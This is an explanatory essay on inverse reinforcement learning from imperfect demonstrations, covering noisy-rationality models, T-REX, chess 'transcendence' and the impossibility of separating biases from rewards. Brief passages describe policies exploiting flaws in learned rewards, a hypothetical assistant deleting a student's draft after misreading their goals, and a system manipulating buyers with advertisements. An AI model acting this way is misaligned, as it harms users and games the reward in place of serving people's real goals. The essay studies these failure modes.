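# Learning better behaviour from imperfect demonstrations: how far inferred rewards can surpass the people they come from

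## What does it mean to learn a goal from imperfect behaviour?

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, a numerical score for what the agent is after, from its policy or its observed behaviour. The original formulation assumed that the agent was good at getting what it wanted. People often are not, which raises the questions of what a machine can learn from someone who does a task badly and whether it could then do the task better than they did.

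A novice uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a cup. The gripper drifts to the right, overshoots, comes back, bumps the saucer and closes on the handle on the third try. The recorded path is wobbly and includes a collision, but the novice wanted to grasp the cup fairly quickly without breaking anything. A person watching separates that goal from the mistakes without thinking, whereas a program that has only the recording needs an explicit rule to do so.

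Imperfect demonstrations are common. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of robot operators of uneven skill and the human raters who supervise language models. A person's behaviour may also be imperfect only temporarily, while they are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a film viewer who tries a range of genres before finding that they like thrillers best, while a recommendation system observes every choice, including the early mistakes.

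### States, actions, rewards and returns

The standard description divides a task into steps. At each step the world is in some state (here, the positions of the arm, the cup and the saucer), and the demonstrator takes an action, such as a small push of the joystick. The demonstrator is the person or program whose behaviour the learner observes. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration is one recorded run of the task, stored as a sequence of states and usually actions. A reward function assigns a number to each step. The true reward represents what the demonstrator wants, and the learner normally cannot see it. The learned reward is the learner's estimate of the true reward.

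The return of a run is the total reward collected over it, usually with later rewards discounted. A discounted reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and grasping the cup is worth 1, a grasp at step 10 yields a return of about 0.35 and a grasp at step 20 about 0.12, so discounting already favours a quicker grasp. Because the policy and the world both involve chance, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score a policy π by its expected return, J(π), the average return over all the runs the policy might produce.

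### Copying the behaviour or inferring the goal

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. If the novice pushed right 30% of the time when the cup lay to the left, the cloned policy will do so about as often. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the novice's movements, perhaps a high value for holding the cup and a penalty for touching the saucer. A separate step then trains a policy to collect as much of that reward as possible, by whatever path.

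There are good reasons to infer a demonstrator's reward rather than copy their actions, even when the demonstrator is excellent. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of highway driving, where blindly following an expert's path fails because the traffic is different each time. The driver's trade-offs between speed, lane and distance from other cars still apply. They also compared copying with reward learning on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares with rewards hidden in a few regions. The copying program repeated the expert's action in any square where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere. It needed far more demonstrations than the reward-learning program to come near the expert's return. Because the expert on that grid was optimal, the experiment could show that reward learning needs fewer demonstrations,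 but not that it can surpass the demonstrator.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, list outperforming humans first among their reasons for learning a reward, ahead of transfer to new settings. Researchers adopted this goal after they had begun studying reward learning.

### Where the problem came from

According to an entry on the subject at LessWrong, an online forum, Stuart Russell raised the question in 1998, partly because humans and animals have no reward function that anyone can inspect directly. Ng and Russell (2000) formalised it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They asked which reward functions make a given policy optimal, described all of them, and derived three algorithms for choosing one. The most realistic of the three works from a finite number of recorded runs.

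Many rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well. One is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, but many others are less trivial. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed a rule of thumb for choosing among the candidates, which was to prefer the reward under which the observed policy stands out most clearly from the alternatives. Their formulation assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, so it did not account for demonstrators who make mistakes, such as novices.

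Four years later Abbeel and Ng used the inference to train policies. They also loosened the assumption, so that the expert only has to try to maximise an unknown reward, "without necessarily succeeding". They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as being in the right-hand lane or having just hit another car. The expected return of any policy is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, meaning the discounted amount of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until that margin is no more than a small tolerance ε. Then some policy in the collection, or a random mixture of several, earns a true return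 within ε of the expert's.

The guarantee holds even if the algorithm never finds the true reward, because two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return whatever the reward weights are. But it only guarantees performance equal to the expert's, so a policy that matches a mediocre expert's feature expectations will be mediocre too. To aim to outperform the demonstrator, the learner needs some account of how the demonstrator's actions fall short of their goal.

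### A model of people who choose imperfectly

The usual account is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality. It holds that people choose better actions more often, in a precise proportion:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), or in short, P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)).

P(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The model is therefore slightly odd in assuming that people can make mistakes at every step but value each action as though they will make none afterwards. The number β measures how closely people's choices follow these values. At β = 0, the values have no effect and the person picks uniformly at random. As β goes to infinity, the probability of taking the best action approaches 1. Suppose pushing left, towards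 the cup, has a value of 1 and pushing right has a value of 0. The novice pushes left half the time at β = 0, 73% of the time at β = 1, and more than 99% of the time at β = 5.

A learner uses the formula in reverse, inferring the goal from the moves. Suppose a cup is on the left and a bottle is on the right, and the learner does not know which one the novice wants. In ten moves, the novice pushes left seven times and right three times. With β = 1 and the values above (swapped if the bottle is the goal), each push to the left multiplies the odds in favour of the cup by about 2.7, and each push to the right cancels one push to the left. If the two goals started out equally likely, the four net pushes to the left make the odds about 55 to 1 in favour of the cup. With β = 0, the odds would never change. With infinite β, neither goal could explain the moves, because a perfect chooser would not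 push both ways. The model is useful for imperfect demonstrations when β is between these extremes, so that a mistake counts as weak evidence against the true goal but does not rule it out.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the exponential formula starting from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for good enough. The derivation assumes only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average. The probability distribution that adds no further information, the one with maximum entropy, is then the exponential formula, and each size of shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. The result applies to choices among whole runs as well as single actions, and it extends to negative β, which describes someone who favours the worst option.

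The derivation justifies the formula for an observer who knows nothing about the form of people's mistakes. Psychologists know a good deal about it, and Armstrong and Mindermann stress that people often err in the same direction each time. The model cannot represent these systematic errors. They also point out that the model can fail to distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with mild ones. This happens because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

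### What counts as better

A learner infers a reward from demonstrations and trains a policy on it. The policy surpasses the demonstrations if it earns more return than they did under the true reward, rather than the learned one. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) argued in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that this should be possible in principle whenever a learner can work out the intentions behind a poor performance.

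Outperforming the demonstrations can mean beating their average score or, more strictly, beating the best one. Brown and colleagues' results on Atari video games show the difference. Each game had twelve demonstrations, produced by game-playing programs saved at various stages of their training. In Space Invaders, the average demonstration scored 332.9 and the best scored 600. GAIL, an imitation method that trains a policy to produce behaviour resembling the demonstrator's, scored 370.2, which beat the average but fell well short of the best. It had an advantage, too, since its training data came only from the program that had produced the best run. Brown and colleagues' own method, T-REX, learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It scored 1,032.5, well above the best demonstration.

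A policy can outperform every demonstration and still fall short of the optimum, the highest return that any policy could earn. In Pong, the demonstrations averaged −15.6 and the best scored −6. T-REX averaged −2.0, which beat every demonstration but still meant losing on average, whereas a perfect player wins by 21 points. Kim and colleagues define the suboptimality gap as the best attainable return minus the return actually earned. A poor demonstrator has a wide gap, so a policy can beat that demonstrator by a large factor and remain far from the optimum.

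The scoring also affects the comparison, in both directions. The best demonstration is the luckiest of twelve single runs, so it is a hard standard for a policy's average score to meet. But the T-REX figures come from the best of three training attempts, each averaged over 30 games, which somewhat overstates the method's performance.

To tell whether a learner has surpassed its demonstrator, an experimenter needs a true reward that can be measured, such as a game score. When Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a driving simulator, one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible. Each learned policy resembled the style it was trained on, and the learned weight on collisions was positive for the nasty style and negative for the nice one. But nobody had written down a true reward for any of the styles, so they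 could not report whether the program was better at nasty driving than the person who demonstrated it.

### Two senses of "reliable"

A learned reward may be reliable in that it ranks behaviour correctly, so that whichever of two ways of doing the task has the higher true return also gets the higher learned return. Or it may be reliable in that a policy trained on it performs well under the true reward. Which sense matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate point out that someone who only wants a machine to imitate a skill need not care whether the inferred preferences are the demonstrator's real ones, as long as they help the training. Someone who wants to know what a person values needs those preferences to be accurate.

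A reward that ranked every possible policy correctly would also train a good one, provided that training found its maximum. But a reward can train a good policy without ranking them all correctly, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues give an extreme case. A person chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of actions, and their average shortfall from the best action shrinks towards zero with practice. An observer can do well by assigning all the reward to whichever action the person took last. The total shortfall from acting on that guess is hardly larger than the person's own while learning. Yet the guess doesn't indicate how the remaining actions compare, and they prove that no algorithm can guarantee an accurate estimate of the full reward from watching such a person.

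The same split appeared in the Atari experiments. In the game Q\*bert, the reward that Brown and colleagues learned tracked the true score poorly. To their surprise, the policy trained on it still averaged 32,345.8 points, against 800 for the best demonstration, the largest margin in their results. The policy had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration contained.

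A learned reward that looks accurate can also cause trouble. Researchers can check its ranking only against the runs they have, and it may put all of those in the right order but still give too high a score to some kind of behaviour that none of them contains. Training a policy amounts to searching for whatever scores highest under the learned reward, so it may find that behaviour.

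## Why might the inferred reward be better than the behaviour?

A reward inferred from poor demonstrations can lead to better behaviour for four reasons. Random errors average out over many observations. A goal still applies in situations that the demonstrator never met. A machine may plan or move better than the person it learns from. And people can often recognise a good outcome that they could not have produced themselves. These reasons hold under different conditions, and averaging out errors does not require inferring a reward.

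### Random errors average out

Suppose a person chooses 20 times between option A, worth 1, and option B, worth 0, and follows the noisily rational model with β = 1. They pick A with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, so a typical record contains 15 choices of A and 5 of B. The learner knows β and knows that one option is worth 1 and the other 0, but initially considers each option equally likely to be the better one. Each choice of A multiplies the odds in A's favour by e, and each choice of B divides them by e, so after all 20 choices the odds are e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. The learner then picks A every time and earns 1 per choice, while the person averages 0.73.

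The learner can fail by chance. A person like this picks B more often than A in about 0.7% of 20-choice records and picks each equally often in another 1.6%, though both outcomes are rarer in longer records. The method also needs the same choice to come up repeatedly, and it needs the person to pick the better option more than half the time. If habit makes them pick B most of the time, a longer record makes the learner more confident that B is better, which is wrong.

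The gain in this example comes from picking A every time, which doesn't require inferring a reward. A clone that reproduces the person's frequencies picks A 75% of the time and does about as well as they did. But a majority clone, which always takes the action it has seen most often, picks A every time and earns 1, the same as the reward learner, without estimating what A is worth. So we can conclude that inferring a reward was useful only if the reward learner beats the majority clone as well as the person.

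### Copying without the mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess as a large-scale test of when a model that only imitates can earn a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced its training data. They first proved that plain imitation cannot do this in their setting, where every expert is equally likely to supply the answer in any situation. With unlimited data, the model's action probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

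The solution is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely action. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it has learned. Near 0, it almost always takes the most likely action, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues proved that this works for a single expert who answers at random a fixed share of the time and is otherwise right. It also works for a group whose members each master one part of the task and guess at random elsewhere, because the right answers all favour the same action while the guesses are spread across all of them.

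The researchers trained each model on human games from the chess site Lichess, using only games by players rated up to a set ceiling. The models received the moves and results as text, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set at three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

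The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature of the weakest model from 1 to 0.001, its estimated chance of winning rose from 37.8% by an average of only 2.15 percentage points, but in some positions it rose by more than 5 points. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably well until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

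The researchers attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety. In positions common enough to compare, the recorded moves varied less as the rating ceiling rose. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player with random errors added, but a 1,500 player does not resemble a 2,000 player with random errors added. The chess experiments do not isolate this explanation, because skill and variety changed together. In a small simulation with five artificial experts, the researchers varied diversity separately, and the model surpassed the best expert when diversity was high and temperature was low.

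In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to imitate text by simulated experts about a network of invented facts. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This was possible because, on a typical question, about 20 experts gave the correct answer while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers.

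A majority vote fails when most people share the same misconception, but Abreu and colleagues found that imitation can sometimes succeed even then. In one set of runs, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote more often about what they knew than about what they did not. With enough such experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, because people who knew about a question had in effect cast more of the votes on it.

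Mistakes that weak players share are harder to avoid when those players are the only source of demonstrations. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined Maia-2, which predicts the move a human of a given rating would play. They collected more than a million positions in which its top prediction is a blunder for the lowest-rated players but the best move for higher-rated players. A clone that plays the lowest-rated players' most common move would presumably repeat those blunders. The researchers selected the positions for this pattern, so the total does not show how often weak players agree on a bad move.

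Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the model's final layer, using the best moves as targets. The model's accuracy at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions it had not trained on. The imitator therefore already contained the information needed for better moves but lacked a signal for which moves to prefer. However, Maia-2 had learned from strong players as well as weak ones, so the result does not show that weak play alone contains that information.

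### What a reward adds

In tasks with several steps, a majority clone can fail even when every error is random. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the exponential formula to whole paths, so that a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If turning left at a junction leads to one route worth 1 and turning right leads to five routes worth 0.5 each, the left turn has weight e^1, or 2.7, and the right turn has weight 5 × e^0.5, or 8.2. A driver who follows the formula turns right 75% of the time because there are more routes on the right.

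The driver averages 0.62 per trip. A majority clone, which copies the driver's most common turn, always goes right and earns 0.5, less than the driver. A learner that estimates the value of each route from enough trips will find that the left-hand route is best and always take it, earning 1. A clone could also find this route by copying the most common complete route, since the driver takes the left-hand route on 25% of trips and each of the others on 15%. But complete runs seldom repeat in longer tasks. In the chess data of Zhang and colleagues, most positions after move 16 occurred only once.

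A reward also lets a learner combine evidence from different situations. Suppose a person picks A over B in 15 of 20 choices, and B over C in 15 of 20, but never has to choose between A and C. A table of the person's most common actions has no entry for A against C. Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, odds of 3 to 1 imply that the values of the two options differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. The learner can add the two differences, conclude that A is worth about 2.2 more than C, and pick A.

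Abbeel and Ng tested something close to a majority clone in their 128-by-128 grid world. They divided the grid into 64 regions, and the clone took whichever action the expert had used most often in its current region. It never matched the expert, however many demonstrations it had, because one action per region was too crude. Their reward learner instead gave each region a reward weight, and it came close to the expert after only a few demonstrations. These coarse regions were enough for the reward because a planner worked out the individual moves. However, the planner already had a model of how the grid behaved, which the learner would otherwise have had to acquire.

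Ziebart and colleagues found that a goal inferred from some taxi trips could help predict others. They recorded 25 drivers over more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh. They assumed that a driver's trade-offs between road types, speeds and turns stay the same whatever the destination, so they could learn one set of weights from trips to many places. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The test measured how well the model predicted drivers' routes, not whether the inferred weights would have produced better ones.

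Imitators can also generalise beyond the situations in their data. Abreu and colleagues asked their model questions that no single expert could answer, because each required combining a fact known to one expert with a fact known to another. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule, and more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. So a reward's advantage in new situations depends on how well the competing clone generalises. It also depends on whether the reward's features mean the same thing there. For example, a penalty for touching the saucer is useful in a new kitchen only if the robot can recognise the saucer.

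Machines' own abilities can also help them outperform the demonstrator. When Brown and colleagues presented T-REX, they noted that computers and robots can act with speed, precision and exact timing once they have a well-defined goal. The novice with the joystick may never have produced a smooth path to the cup, but a program with the right reward can try thousands of paths in simulation and keep the best one, even if it resembles none of the recordings.

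In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) compared clones with policies trained on a learned reward. Both methods started from the same demonstrations by partly trained programs. The table gives true scores for three Atari games and for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | Policy from learned reward |
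|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beam Rider | 1,524.0 | 2,216.0 | 1,268.6 | 7,220.0 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59.0 | 29.75 | 94.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 187.7 | −115.9 | 972.9 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14.0 | 8.6 | −9.5 |

The learned reward led to a better score than the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where the clone did much better. Brown and colleagues say that a clone usually performs about as well as the average demonstration, and at best slightly better if the demonstrator's mistakes are roughly uniform and random. If the demonstrator is a partly trained program, it probably lacks the better strategy altogether, so copying its most common actions would not produce that strategy. The policies trained on a reward had millions of steps of practice in which to find it, but they needed a simulator and a reward that remained accurate for behaviour outside the demonstrations.

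People can also provide information by judging performances they could not produce themselves. Brown and colleagues note that some people do a task well but struggle to show it by guiding a robot's arm or steering it remotely, while others lack the precision, timing or physical ability to do it at all. Both groups may still recognise a good run. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes the same gap in models that learned to check whether a route through a network visits every point once and returns to its start, but could not produce such routes.

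This judgement helps only if the learner has access to it. A recording conveys some of it, because the novice stops trying once the gripper has closed on the handle. Ranking the attempts, or marking the collisions as mistakes, would convey much more.

It may still seem odd that inferring a reward first should help, when the same data could have trained the policy directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that this extra step can lose information but cannot create any. For learning from comparisons between outputs, it proves that training directly and training through a reward give the same policy if the optimisation is exact and the rewards and policies come from equally flexible families. The tie between the reward learner and the majority clone in the 20-choice example is loosely similar.

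In practice the two methods often differ, and Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations on models that write summaries. They found most support for the explanation that a rule for judging results can be simpler than a rule for producing them. A learner then needs less data to find the judging rule, and later training need only consider policies that do well by some simple rule. The grid world also fits this explanation, since 64 weights replaced instructions for more than 16,000 squares.

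*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), which uses a learned verifier to choose among proposed actions, cites a theoretical result on the advantage of learning a verifier over imitation. When experts solve a task in varied ways, the shortfall from imitating them shrinks no faster than the square root of 1/n, where n is the number of examples, whereas a verifier's error can shrink in proportion to 1/n. With a hundred times as many examples, the imitator's shortfall might fall to a tenth and the verifier's error to a hundredth. But the verifier in that result learns from examples labelled with rewards, which ordinary demonstrations lack.

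### Why classic methods stop near the demonstrator's level

The best-known early methods for inferring rewards did not use most of these advantages, because they aimed to reproduce the demonstrator's results. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches the expert's feature expectations. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that if the match is exact, the learner can do neither worse nor better than the demonstrator.

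Suppose the novice grasps the cup in eight runs out of ten and hits the saucer in three. A policy that matches those features does both at the same rates. *Superhuman Fairness* (2023) notes that such a policy's expected cost equals the average cost of the demonstrations, so it does worse than the better ones.

Abbeel and Ng left one way past this limit. A designer can inspect the policies their algorithm produces and pick a favourite, which may be better than the expert. If the algorithm mixes the policies automatically instead, the mixture's return is close to the expert's.

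Feature matching is ambiguous because many different policies can match the same features. Maximum-entropy inference resolves this ambiguity. Ziebart and colleagues choose the most random distribution over paths that matches the features, because it adds no preferences beyond those needed to fit the data. In a world without chance events, the exponential formula above gives this distribution. To fit the weights, the algorithm compares the feature values in the demonstrations with their expected values under the model. It raises the weight of any feature that the model produces too rarely, lowers the weight of any it produces too often, and stops when the demonstrated and expected values match. Ziebart and colleagues write that the learner then "performs equivalently to the agent's demonstrated behavior".

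In the 20-choice example, the only feature is whether the person picked A, and its average is 0.75. The fitted weight is ln 3, or about 1.1, and the resulting policy picks A 75% of the time. It earns 0.75 per choice, no more than the demonstrations did. The inferred reward correctly ranks A above B, though, so a planner that maximised it would pick A every time and do better than the person. The limit in this example comes from using the matching policy.

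Brown and colleagues argue more broadly that maximum-entropy methods can cope with occasional errors but still look for a reward that "justifies" the demonstrations, which ties the result to the demonstrator's performance. The 20 choices show that this is too pessimistic about the reward when errors are purely random, but the criticism is fair when a fault recurs. If the novice's gripper nearly always drifts to the right, a reward that scores the recordings highly may favour the right-hand side, and maximising it would preserve or even exaggerate the drift.

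Methods that assume the demonstrations are optimal have a more basic problem. Ziebart and colleagues noted that there may be no reward under which imperfect behaviour is both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. If two of the novice's runs differ only in that one hits the saucer, any reward that makes both optimal must give them the same return. That reward cannot penalise hitting the saucer, even though the novice was trying to avoid it.

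Some later methods aim to beat the demonstrations rather than match them. *Superhuman Fairness* describes a method that looks for runs that are better than each demonstration by a margin on every measured feature. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) reports that the margin also supports guarantees about performance beyond the training examples, which plain feature matching lacks. For the cup, such a method would look for runs that are quicker than the recorded ones and involve fewer collisions. Someone must first specify that delay and collisions are undesirable, which feature matching does not require.

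## What if people's mistakes are systematic?

Averaging over many observations removes random errors, but not errors that tend in the same direction. In the earlier 20-choice example, option A was worth 1 and option B was worth 0. Suppose a different person, who tends to choose the worse option, perhaps out of habit, picks B 15 times and A 5 times. The learner still assumes noisy rationality with β = 1, so the same calculation gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 that B is the better option.

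The learner then picks B every time and earns nothing, while the person averages 0.25 per choice. A clone that reproduces the person's frequencies also averages 0.25, and a coin toss would average 0.5. Inferring a reward therefore does worse than copying the person or ignoring the record. More data makes the error worse. After 200 choices in the same proportions, the odds in favour of B are e^100 to 1, or about 10^43 to 1.

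Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a more lifelike case, in which a graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Psychologists call this tendency to underestimate how long work will take the planning fallacy. The noisily rational model doesn't account for this bias, so a learner using it cannot tell whether the student underestimated the time and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. A learner that attributes the student's behaviour to a weakness for immediate rewards may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that then deletes the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

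### One behaviour, many explanations

A learner could try to infer the bias along with the reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, the process that turns the reward into a policy, including any biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the person's behaviour if p(R) is the policy the person follows. They also assume the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so further observation could not help.

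Suppose, to keep things simple, that the person always picks B. The table gives four pairs that fit.

| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rational: picks the option with the higher reward | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-rational: picks the option with the lower reward | 0 | −1 |
| Indifferent: picks B whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Habitual: picks B unless A is worth at least 2 more | 1 | 0 |

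The last row is the true one in this example, but all four rows will always predict the same choices. More generally, behaviour by itself cannot rule out any reward, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy.

Behaviour does narrow down the combinations of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an experiment by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in which simulated diners walked around a grid of vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and doughnut shops. Some of the diners were prone to temptation when they passed a doughnut shop. The learner inferred their tastes reasonably well, but it chose among only six planners, none of them anti-rational. Even so, it sometimes concluded only that either a diner's choices were very noisy or the diner didn't foresee temptation.

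Because of this ambiguity, a learner that acts on its guess can do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the worst-case regret (another name for the suboptimality gap) of any policy is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could suffer, and that watching the person does not lower this bound. If there are two options, each worth anything from −1 to 1, the worst mistake is to take one worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1 in that case, and no rule can guarantee less.

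Choosing the simplest explanation, meaning the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, does not select the right pair either. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The indifferent pair's program is barely longer than this, because its planner is the shortest program and its reward is zero. The rational pair needs one extra rule, which gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. A realistic pair must also describe where the person falls short of their goals and by how much, which takes more code.

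This argument assumes, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, that people's mistakes are complicated to describe even for someone who already knows their behaviour. If a simple recipe could identify those mistakes from behaviour, the realistic pair might not be longer after all. Even then, simplicity would not separate a reward from its opposite. Adding little more than two minus signs to a program for the realistic pair turns it into a program for the opposite reward, pursued by a planner that reverses the sign again.

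A learner can even cause the errors that it mistakes for preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the products. The purchases are equally consistent with a rational buyer who values the product and a manipulated buyer who does not.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People infer each other's goals every day, so they must use more than a record of actions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a contestant at a spelling bee who gets a letter wrong, swears, blushes and looks at the floor. Anyone watching would conclude that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. This conclusion relies on the assumption that embarrassment is evidence of a missed goal, which they call a normative assumption. It cannot be learned from observation, because pairs of planners and rewards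 that predict the same behaviour also predict the same blushing. But people broadly agree on which behaviour is irrational, so a small set of such assumptions might cover many cases.

In a more modest attempt, Shah and colleagues first assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. This is a strong assumption, since people may have separate habits for separate kinds of task. By itself, it also doesn't rule out an anti-rational planner, who could also be consistent. So they further assumed either that the learner knows the true reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

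In the 20-choice example, the learner can correct for the person's bias if it also sees choices whose rewards are known. Suppose an experimenter sets the prizes in some other choices, and the person picks the worse option 75% of the time. If the same bias applies to A and B, each choice of B is three times as likely if A is the better option than if B is. The original 15 choices of B and 5 of A now give odds of 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1, that A is better. The learner therefore picks A every time and earns an average of 1, four times the person's average.

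The known choices might instead show that the person picks B 75% of the time whether B is better or worse. Then the record gives no evidence about which option is worth more, and the odds stay even. An experimenter therefore has to vary the prizes to find out which kind of bias the person has. Assuming that people are close to optimal would not help here, because that is false for someone who picks the worse option most of the time, and it would lead the learner back to B.

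### Trying to learn the bias

Shah and colleagues tested both approaches with six simulated demonstrators in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a positive or negative reward. One demonstrator planned perfectly, and the other five each had a different bias. A short-sighted demonstrator saw only nearby rewards. An overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping, and an underconfident one exaggerated it. The last two valued immediate rewards too highly, like a person who would wait an extra day for $10 more if the payment were a month away, but not if it were due today. One of them set off for a large reward and gave in to a smaller one on the way, while the other foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous path around it. Each of the six also had a noisy version, making twelve demonstrators in all.

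The learner represented the planner as a neural network that imitates the step-by-step calculation of which squares are worth reaching. In the method with known rewards, it trained the network to predict the demonstrator's moves, using the demonstrator's policies and the rewards from 7,000 mazes. It then froze the network and, for 1,000 further mazes, adjusted its estimate of the rewards until the network's predicted moves matched the demonstrator's. Finally, an optimal planner used the inferred rewards, and the researchers recorded the percentage of the maximum true reward it collected.

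The table compares this method with networks trained to assume a fixed kind of demonstrator. The last column replaces the network with an exact calculation designed for an optimal demonstrator.

| Demonstrator | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes noisily rational | Network learns the planner | Exact calculation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| Noisily rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 8.7 |
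| Gives in to temptation | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 96.1 |
| Gives in to temptation, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 47.7 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner gave the best average score, mainly because it avoided very low scores. Assuming the demonstrator was optimal could reduce the score to less than a tenth of the maximum when the demonstrator was noisy, but did little harm when the demonstrator was biased and free of noise. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a biased demonstrator usually still ends up at the best square, and a planner that knows where that square is can collect nearly all the reward. The assumption might do more harm in a task with less obvious goals.

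They conclude that the neural network's inaccuracy far outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their figures support this for the six demonstrators without noise, where the exact calculation always did better. But for five of the six noisy demonstrators, learning the planner did better, often by a wide margin. So a learned planner, though less precise, can be preferable to an exact one that makes the wrong assumption about noise.

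The method without known rewards began with a network trained on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusted the planner and the rewards for the biased demonstrators. It averaged between 85% and 86.4%, depending on whether it adjusted them together or in turns. Without that initial training, the averages fell to 2.6% and −3.9%. This is what one would expect from the impossibility argument when nothing in the method favours a sensible planner over a perverse one.

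The failed version nevertheless predicted behaviour well. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, the version that scored 2.6% correctly predicted 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's moves, against 63.6% for the same method with an optimal starting point. Accurate prediction is therefore poor evidence of an accurate reward. Long-term plans can also lead a model to predict well but infer the wrong reward. If only correct predictions count, a runner who gets up at five on 59 mornings to train for a race on the sixtieth is hard to distinguish from someone who enjoys getting up at five.

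### What a known bias reveals

If a learner had the right model of someone's bias, it might learn more from them than from a perfect decision-maker. Even random mistakes have this effect. A perfect decision-maker picks A every time, whether A is worth 1 more than B or 2 more. A noisily rational person with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so a learner that sees enough choices can estimate how much more A is worth, as well as which option is better.

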